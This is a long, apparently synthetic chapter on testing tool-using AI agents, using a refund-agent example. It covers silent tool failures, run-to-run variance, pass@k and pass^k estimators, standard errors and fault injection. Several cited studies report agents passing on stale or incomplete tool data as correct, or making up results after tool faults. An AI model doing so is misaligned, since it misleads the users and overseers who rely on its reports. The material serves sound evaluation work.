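In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for this kind of fault in 15 scientific databases and similar resources that agents can use through a system called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information or functions were missing or unclear, with no warning to the agent or the user. Missing data was the most common problem. They traced 52 cases to the database's own programming interface and 25 to the *wrapper*, the code that presents the interface to the agent as a tool. The agent usually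 reported open errors, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention that results might be incomplete. Because the team searched for suspected faults, the count doesn't measure how often ordinary requests encounter one. The equivalent test for the shop compares each reply from `find_order` with the order in the database, including some very long orders.

A description can also be true but leave out something the agent needs. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. The system writes requests that a user might make and looks for calls that crash the tool or lead to a wrong answer. To find wrong answers, it words the same request in several ways. It flags the request if the agent's calls differ, the tool's replies differ and the agent's answers don't match the one that a language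 model gives most often.

One of the tools searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. An agent searching for cancer papers from 2020 put "2020" among its search words and got a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special format for dates, which the tool's description didn't mention. Once the researchers added the format to the description, the agent found papers from the right year.

A person has to review ToolFuzz's results, because 534 of the 1,156 requests it flagged for wrong answers were false alarms. The real failures still helped improve a tool's description. On a set of file-management tasks, an agent with a command-line tool succeeded 21.5% of the time with the tool's original description and 30.4% after a model rewrote it using ToolFuzz's findings. A rewrite without those findings raised the success rate to only 25.4%.

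### Whether the agent's calls conform

The contract also applies to the caller. The harness can check each call against the input schema before running the tool and reject, for example, an `issue_refund` call that has no amount. This catches malformed calls, but not valid calls with the wrong values, such as a $42 refund for the wrong order.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, counted malformed tool calls separately from calls that were valid but unhelpful. They gave an agent the same tool rules either as prose or as a formal schema. Malformed calls fell from an average of 5.39 per run with prose to 3.72 with the schema, while valid but unhelpful calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Part of that rise may be due to the counting method, because only well-formed calls could be counted as unhelpful. More detailed error messages changed neither figure. This was a small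 pilot with eight tasks and a single model of 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the agent never completed a task under any condition. The results support distinguishing the two errors but can't show whether schemas help a capable agent succeed.

Calls can also go wrong because the tools have changed since the team last tested the agent. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied changes that don't affect what a tool does. On 300 dialogues with the model Qwen3.5-9B, outdated examples and other edits to the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and changes to the schema, such as renamed arguments, lowered it by 0.7. Adding a tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all three kinds of change combined.

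The first effect amounts to four dialogues and the second to two, so both could easily be noise. The third also needs some caution, because the model had only one tool in the original dialogues. The extra tool gave it a choice it had never had to make, and an agent with five tools may react differently. In a separate test with harsher changes, the stronger GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points. Still, the result suggests that if the shop adds an `issue_store_credit` tool, it should rerun the refund tasks as a precaution, even though `issue_refund` hasn't changed.

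A schema check could catch most of the failures in this study. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the harness send the model a list of the errors in its call and ask for a corrected call. With all three changes in place, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3%. In a separate run, simply asking again raised it to only 72.7%. Sigdel and Baral found no such benefit from detailed messages, possibly because their model was too small to use them. Neither study's repair method can help with a valid call to the wrong tool.

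### Checking versions at run time

The shop may test one version of a tool and later find that its agent is calling another. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that checks each call against an approved contract before the tool runs. The contract includes the tool's name, permitted versions and input schema, the permissions a caller needs and the strongest side effect allowed. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the approved interface file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The program recalculates the fingerprint when it starts and blocks calls if the result doesn't match the stored one. For other violations, it can decide to block the call, hold it for a person to review or let it through with a warning, and the harness has to carry out that decision.

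Gupta tried the program on 45 constructed cases. It caught all 35 unsafe calls and let through all 10 safe ones, whereas a schema check alone caught 8 of the 35. The schema check missed, for example, a kind of call that used the contract for opening a support ticket but named the tool for closing one. Gupta wrote the cases to exercise the program's own checks, so the perfect score shows that those checks work as designed. It is unknown how many faults they would catch in real traffic.

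These checks have two gaps. If someone edits the interface file while the program is running, nothing happens until the next restart. The more serious gap is that the program checks only the interface and the details that come with the call. If the shop's payment provider starts to read amounts in cents instead of dollars, the name, version, schema and fingerprint of `issue_refund` stay the same. Every check passes, and the customer with the cracked kettle gets 42 cents instead of $42.

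The contract test for promised effects would catch this only if it ran after the change and against the provider's own test system, because the shop's stand-in payment service would still handle amounts in dollars. The shop therefore has to repeat its contract tests on a schedule, even when its own engineers have changed nothing.

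## Repeated runs and how many are enough

A tool that meets its contract does the same thing whenever it gets the same arguments in the same starting state. The agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so a pass rate from one run per task depends partly on luck. The shop has to know how much before it acts on that rate.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software around it picks one according to the *temperature* setting. Above zero, the software picks at random, and higher temperatures give improbable tokens a better chance. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so two runs that start from the same text should be identical.

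In practice, repeated runs still differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The environment also adds variation, for example when a tool replies late or a simulated customer words her complaint differently.

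Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how soon repeated runs of coding agents diverge on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports. With the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference between two runs came at the 5th token at temperature 1.0. Temperature 0 only delayed it to the 56th token, and both points fall within roughly the first 1% of the trajectory.

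Two runs of the same task can start almost identically and end very differently. A model's output depends on everything it has already written, so one different word can change the next tool call and, in turn, the result that the model works from. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the task was to let programmers loop directly over `Paginator`, a part of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens were the same, then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched inside a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug. This pair doesn't prove that the wording decided the result, because the runs had many later chances to diverge.

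### How far single-run scores spread

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. A team that ran a combination only once might have published any of its ten scores as the agent's result. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. DeepSWE-preview with one harness averaged 31.4%, but its single-run scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, so a reported rise from 29% to 32% could be due to run-to-run variation alone.

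Setting the temperature to 0 didn't narrow the spread, and it lowered that agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both settings. Using temperature 0 won't make tests repeatable, and a team that does so may measure a worse agent than the one it plans to deploy.

The cure is more runs. If σ is the standard deviation of the single-run scores and Δ is the improvement a team wants to detect, each agent needs about

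n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs of every task. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues give these counts for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they saw:

| Improvement to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
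| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs. The counts also assume 500 tasks, and a smaller set needs more.

The spread in scores between runs differs from agent to agent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues had agents find the faulty component in 90 recorded software failures. Using OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three attempts at the whole set, while the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four tasks, variation between repeats of the same configuration accounts for 53.9% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences between configurations. The shop therefore can't borrow a run count from somebody else's agent and should first run its own set a few times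 to measure the spread.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. pass@k suits tasks where a failed attempt does little harm and somebody can pick out a successful one, such as writing code that has to satisfy known tests. A failed refund may send money to the wrong person, so the shop cares more about pass^k. If four customers make the same report of a cracked kettle, pass^4 is the probability that the agent handles all four correctly.

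Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. With the second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single run. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%.

Pass^k and pass@k can also change separately. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its single-run success rate rose in all five business areas, and its pass^k also rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

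To estimate both quantities for one task, suppose s of N runs succeeded, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(N, k).

The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and the second is the share that contain only successes. Both require at least k runs, and the shop computes them for each task before averaging across tasks. They are *unbiased*, meaning they are correct on average over many repetitions of the evaluation.

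With 6 successes in 8 runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70 = 0.21, not the 0.32 you get by raising the observed pass rate of 6/8 to the fourth power.

The shortcut is too high on average because it can count the same lucky success more than once. Suppose a task's true success rate is 50%, so pass^2 is 0.25, and the shop runs it twice. The chances of zero, one and two successes are 25%, 50% and 25%. The squared pass rates for these outcomes are 0, 0.25 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 0, 0 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.25.

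An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.29 for a pass^4 estimate from eight runs of a task whose true success rate is 75%. The 0.21 for one task therefore means little by itself, and only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

A second shortcut, raising the overall success rate to the fourth power, errs in the other direction. Suppose the refund agent's 80% comes from 50 tasks that it always solves and 50 that it solves 60% of the time. Its pass^4 is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴ = 0.56. The shortcut gives 0.8⁴ = 0.41, which would be right only if the agent had the same 80% chance of solving every task.

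Both errors arise because the fourth power curves upwards, so any spread in the pass rates raises the average of their fourth powers. On a single task, the pass rate the shop observes varies by luck, and the first shortcut wrongly lets that variation raise the estimate. The second shortcut wrongly removes the real differences in pass rate between tasks.

In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had models play 119 winning endgames of Chinese chess against a strong program, three times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games. If its chance of winning had been 22.1% in every position, its pass@3 (the share of positions won at least once) would have been 52.7% and its pass^3 (the share won all three times) 1.1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, because its wins were concentrated in certain positions.

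### How precise an average is

The *standard error* of a score is its typical distance from the true value. When the shop uses a score to forecast how the agent will do on future requests, the score can be off because the shop drew unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the runs went unusually well or badly.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. Suppose the shop draws M tasks at random and runs each N times. Task i has a true success rate ρᵢ, and across the population these rates have variance τ². For a given task, the observed pass rate varies around ρᵢ with variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/N, the usual formula for the share of successes in N independent attempts. Let p̄ be the average of the M observed pass rates. A standard result, the law of total variance, splits its variance in two:

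Var(p̄) = Var(E[p̄ | ρ]) + E[Var(p̄ | ρ)].

The first part is the variance that would remain if the shop knew every task's true rate exactly. It would then be averaging M random draws with variance τ², which gives τ²/M. The second part is the luck of the runs. Averaging it over M tasks gives E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM). Added together,

Var(p̄) = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M.

M divides both parts and N divides only the second. In the refund example, half the tasks have a rate of 1 and half a rate of 0.6, so τ² = 0.04 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

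| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | No limit | No limit | Never below 2.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so 80% from one run of 100 tasks means roughly 72% to 88%.

A common mistake is to treat 500 runs of 100 tasks as if they were 500 separate tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points when the true figure is 2.5. The underestimate is worse with few tasks and many runs of each. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 when they treated all 400 runs as independent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, recommends a confidence interval formula that pools all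 runs in this way, although its later variance formula separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task.

The shop's actual task set contains extra forbidden requests and disputes, so the shop has to apply the formula to each group separately. With one run per task, the 60% pass rate on 30 disputes has a standard error of 8.9 points. The true rate could plausibly be from the low forties to the high seventies, which is a weak basis for deciding whether the agent should handle disputes. The weighted forecast of 88.5% is more precise, with a standard error of about 3 points, because disputes make up only a tenth of the traffic.

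### When to buy tasks and when to buy runs

For a forecast, adding tasks is better than adding runs per task. Mustahsan and colleagues show that spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible gives the lowest variance. When differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The same reasoning applies to reworded versions of a single coding task, where *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) recommends one run per version.

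However, somebody has to write each new task, settle its success criterion and test a reference solution, whereas another run needs only computing time. Once the shop has prepared as many requests as it can, extra runs are the only way left to reduce the error. Repeated runs are also the only way to find out which requests the agent handles unreliably. With one run per task, an agent that always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 60% of the time looks the same as one with an 80% chance on every task. Calculating pass^4 takes at least four runs of each task.

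Tasks don't all need the same number of runs. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, uses 42 tasks. It runs the 23 whose scores varied most four times each, on different layouts, and the other 19 once, but every task keeps its weight in the total. The overall score varied less with these 111 runs than with three runs of every task, which takes 126. The shop could do much the same by running the whole set a few times, then repeating only the tasks whose results change. It should still repeat the others now and then, because five successes in five runs don't rule out a rare failure.

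Sometimes a ranking of models needs results from more harnesses, rather than more tasks or runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 22 benchmarks to find what limits confidence in such rankings. Where the results cover only a few harnesses, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters to a reader picking a model from a public leaderboard, but the shop can ignore it when testing its own agent because it will deploy one model in one harness.

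### Two agents on the same tasks

Extra runs are more worthwhile when the shop is choosing between two models and tests both on the same 100 tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. If the question is only which model does better on these particular tasks, τ² drops out and only run-to-run variation remains. When both agents vary as much as the one in the example, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.9 points with one run per task, 2.2 with five and 1.1 with twenty, and it continues to fall toward zero as runs are added.

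By the formula for run counts, the shop still needs 8 runs of every task with each model to detect a 5-point difference, and 48 to detect a 2-point difference. In the SWE-bench study, nine runs of each task were enough to detect a 2-point difference because that set has five times as many tasks. The total number of runs is about the same.

Milletarì and Kundu show how much it helps to test a model on the same tasks before and after training. On 104 booking tasks, their Qwen model scored 53.4% before the extra training and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores had come from unrelated sets of tasks, the 9.3-point gap would have had a standard error of about 4.8 points and just missed the usual threshold for significance. On the shared tasks, the gap's standard error is 1.1 points. An error that small seems to reflect only random variation between runs,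 so it applies only to these 104 tasks. The gap over all booking requests is less certain because the training helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and only testing more tasks would establish the average effect.

With one run per task, the shop can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. The test uses only the tasks on which exactly one of the two agents succeeded. Two runs of the same example agent would differ on about 24 of the 100 tasks by chance. Suppose two different models also differ on 24 tasks and the second succeeds on 16 of them, an 8-point lead. The test statistic is (|16 − 8| − 1)²/24 = 2.0, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The second model would have to succeed on at least 18 of the 24, a 12-point lead. Regression suites address the further problems of checking whether an update has made the agent worse.

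### Errors that more runs don't remove

All these formulas assume that runs succeed or fail independently. Sharing machines between runs can break that assumption, and it can also bias the results of every run in the same direction.

In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness under six settings for memory and processing limits. It scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended limits strictly enforced. Raising the limits to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent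 could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On a statistics task, for instance, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they write any of the solution.

A thousand runs under the tight limit would give a precise score, but only for an agent short of memory. Anthropic therefore advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set the time, memory and processing limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version.

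Usage limits can also distort results. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes a trial in which three models on free accounts hit their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. This inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, though it hasn't measured the effect. If the shop tests one model on Monday morning and the other on Tuesday night, it can't tell whether a difference in pass rates comes from the models or the timing. It should alternate between the models and spread the runs over several days.

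### Longer tasks

The refund agent needs four tool calls to deal with a cracked kettle. If each call had an independent 99% chance of being right, the agent would get all four right 96% of the time. Over 40 calls, the figure would fall to 67%.

Real agents may do worse than this simple model predicts, because mistakes come in clusters. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that on long trajectories, per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. Part of that drop may occur because later steps are inherently harder.

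Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times each, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 50.5% on those of half an hour to two hours, and was 52.1% on longer tasks. Human time was a rough guide to difficulty. On a scale that gives partial credit, scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, but scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

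They also found that the variance of results was at least 2.37 times as high on long tasks as on short ones for the four strongest models, but was not higher for the weakest. They treat this ratio as a sign of capability and advise buyers to prefer models in which it is high. Most of the ratio seems to follow from the models' success rates, so it adds little to what a buyer can learn from those rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest at a success rate of 50%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93.3% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, which alone multiplies p(1 − p) by 2.2, close to the reported 2.49. A weak model that falls from 18% to 5% moves further from 50%, so its variance shrinks.

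The shop's disputes over several orders take more steps than single refunds and probably vary more from run to run, so they should get a larger share of the repeats.

### A single number for consistency

Some researchers want one figure for how consistent an agent is. Mustahsan and colleagues propose the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patient agree. In the notation used above,

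ICC = τ² / (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks. An agent that always solves 80 tasks and never solves the other 20 has an ICC of 1. The refund agent in the example has an ICC of 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. Mustahsan and colleagues rate an ICC of 0.75 or above as good and one below 0.5 as poor.

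In one study, most models answered each question 64 times on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On its hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. The ICC is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. Its estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. With fewer runs they were too high, because luck makes questions look more different from one another than they are.

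The ICC depends on the tasks as much as on the agent, which makes it a poor target. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every request has an ICC of 0, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. Yet its pass^4 is 0.81, compared with the example agent's 0.56. Mustahsan and colleagues accept that a task set with little variation in difficulty lowers the ICC, but they also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it. By that rule, the shop would distrust an improvement from 80% to 95% on every request. pass^k, reported next to the plain success rate, is easier to interpret correctly.

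### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, took a broader view of reliability, based on how engineers certify aircraft and nuclear plants. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks of τ-bench. Each model had five runs per task, at temperature 0 where the setting was available. They scored four dimensions with twelve metrics:

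| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs agree? | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
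| Safety | How often and how badly does the agent break rules? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

*Calibration* means that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* means that it reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

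When each run either succeeds or fails, a task's consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed pass rate. It is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if exactly half succeed. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate it with an airline agent that grants a customer's refund in three of five identical runs and denies it in two, which scores 0.04. With only five runs, the measure overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. One that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

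Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved, and newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

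The trend is flat partly because most models already coped with tool faults and changed formats about as well as with normal conditions, which left those metrics little room to rise. That can't explain the consistency results, which stayed low. The evidence is fairly narrow, with two benchmarks and one harness for each.

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If the refund agent always fails the same 20 tasks, the shop can learn to recognise such requests and send them to staff. The shop can't do this if the agent fails a different 20 each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability need not be considered separately for a perfect agent, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

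Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, concludes that larger models alone won't solve the problem. Bi and colleagues found something closer to the opposite with newer models. When they replaced GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of failures that the agents diagnosed at least once in three attempts rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share they diagnosed in some attempts but not all fell from between 32% and 36% to between 7% and 8%. The stronger model mainly improved reliability. This result covers one kind of task and one pair of models, but it weakens the claim that capability and reliability advance separately. The reply about harder benchmarks is also of little use to the shop, because refund requests don't get harder when models improve. The objection may well hold for routine refunds long before it holds for agents in general, and the shop can check by tracking pass^k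 with each new model.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that teams drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose. Consistency also isn't enough by itself, since an agent that refuses every refund gets a perfect score for agreement between runs. The shop wants the same correct outcome every time but can allow some variation in the steps. The agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the order, as long as it verifies the customer's identity before it pays.

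## Malformed requests and failing tools

Repeated runs of the kettle task show how consistently the agent handles a complete message with five working tools. But customers make typos and leave things out, and tools time out or return wrong data. The shop deliberately introduces these faults into the request or a tool's reply and runs the task again, but attacks need separate tests.

### Damaged requests

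Some kinds of damage leave the correct outcome unchanged and others don't, so each damaged request needs its own success criterion:

| The customer's message | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Has typing errors, such as "my ketle arived craked, order 1187" | Refund $42 as usual |
| Makes the same request in other words | Refund $42 as usual |
| Gives no order number | Ask for it |
| Reports a cracked kettle, then a parcel that never came | Ask which is true and pay nothing until the answer is clear |
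| Gives order number 1178, which belongs to someone else | Ask her to check the number, without revealing anything about that order |

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) takes its categories from logs of real conversations. The categories include ambiguous or contradictory instructions and users who change the subject halfway. The shop can look for the same problems in its own chat logs.

A language model can add the typing errors. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) prompts one to add two to four fast-typing mistakes without changing numbers, dates, names or meaning. Changing 1187 to 1178, for example, would create a different task, and a grader that still expected a $42 refund would fail an agent that rightly declined to pay.

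Rewording a task can lower an agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and typos. They divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio varied widely between models, and many lost accuracy, though the newest generally did somewhat better.

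An average score over rewordings doesn't show whether an agent can handle every version of the same request. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 easy questions in 136 families of four close variants. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated the probability that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, sixteen correct answers in all. The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure.

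Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 97% chance on every question would get sixteen right in a row only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had a failure in only one of the four variants. The shop should therefore write several versions of each common request and run each one more than once. If only one version fails, the team should check whether that version is harder than it looks, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family.

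The 85.8% isn't a forecast for refund requests, because the questions needed no tools or conversation, more than half included an image, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

### What to do when a tool fails

| Fault | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a read | `find_order` doesn't reply | Retry, then hand over if it still fails |
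| Timeout on a payment | `issue_refund` doesn't reply | Look up the order to see whether the refund went through before trying again |
| Missing tool | `verify_identity` is unavailable | Stop, pay nothing and hand over |
| Renamed parameter | `issue_refund` rejects `amount` and expects `refund_amount` | Correct the call and send it again |
| Truncated result | `find_order` returns 10 items and a total of 12 | Fetch the rest or hand over, and don't tell the customer that an item isn't in the order |
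| Plausible wrong value | `find_order` shows $24 for a kettle that the customer says cost $42 | Verify the price or hand over before paying |

A payment timeout needs one test in which the payment fails and another in which it goes through but the reply is lost. An agent that simply retries will pass the first test but may pay twice in the second, unless the tool treats the repeated call as the same request, as its contract requires.

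Tools can return wrong values for ordinary reasons. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) simulates tools that read an outdated cache, return a related but wrong field, or give an estimate instead of the final figure. In the shop, `find_order` might return the price before a discount.

A retry helps only if the fault is temporary. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from public tool projects. Of the failures in their final fault mix, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were silent faults (wrong or unusable content without an error message), and 9.7% were late or missing replies. About 91% were permanent, recurring on every call until somebody fixed the cause. The share in daily operation is probably lower, because people seldom report a fault that goes away by itself. Silent faults may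 be more common than 19.1%, since somebody has to notice one before reporting it.

### Building a fault-injection test

*Fault injection* means deliberately making a tool fail or return a wrong result at a chosen step. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a program that does this in three stages:

1. The agent attempts the task normally while the program records every tool response.
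2. The agent attempts it again. The program replays the recorded responses but changes exactly one, at a tool and call that the tester has chosen. If the agent then makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
3. The developer applies a possible fix and repeats the second stage with the same fault.

For the kettle task, the shop could replay the recorded reply from `verify_identity` and replace the one from `find_order` with a timeout. Calls that write data have to run against the test database. If the shop replayed a recorded reply from `issue_refund`, the agent would get a confirmation number but the database would stay unchanged.

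Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. All five did worst on defective data that arrived without an error. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, the altered response gave the 2011 census figure with the year attached, and three agents reported it as current.

The third stage shows which faults a fix can cure. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's pass count on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10, but its count on outdated data went from 4 to 3. A retry can't help when the tool returns the same old value. A successful fix applies only to the fault tested. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves, so the pass counts don't measure how often agents fail in real use.

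When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios at temperature 0, the pass-or-fail results didn't change. Other agents' results vary even at that setting, so the shop needs to run each task several times with faults and several times without.

The tester also has to confirm that the fault reached the agent and changed something. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs, but in 118 of them the agent never made the tool call that would have triggered it. Their truncation fault was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of those, for example because the reply had only one row. They kept all these runs in their results, so their figures probably understate the harm.

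*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) leaves out runs in which the fault never fired. This is a better choice, but it can skew the sample. Two of the faults affected a particular tool and fired in only 71% and 74% of runs, so the remaining runs were those in which the agent had chosen to call that tool, and these may be easier or harder than the rest. The shop can reduce this problem by comparing them with clean runs in which the agent made the same call.

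The software that injects faults might itself disturb the agent. Iannillo and colleagues checked for this by running every task with their injector in place but passing all replies through unchanged. The results didn't differ significantly from runs without the injector.

### Loud and silent failures

A tool can fail loudly, with an explicit error, or silently, with a normal-looking reply that has wrong content. To catch a silent failure, the agent has to notice that the content doesn't fit. Kraishan compared the two in 1,920 runs, with six models and 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Each faulted run had one fault, after which the tools worked normally. For the silent fault, the program changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

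A judge model then used the tool call, its result and the agent's next words to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge's input did not identify which runs had faults. On 92 runs that Kraishan had also labelled by hand, the judge's labels matched Kraishan's 86% of the time.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a separate clean run |
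|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

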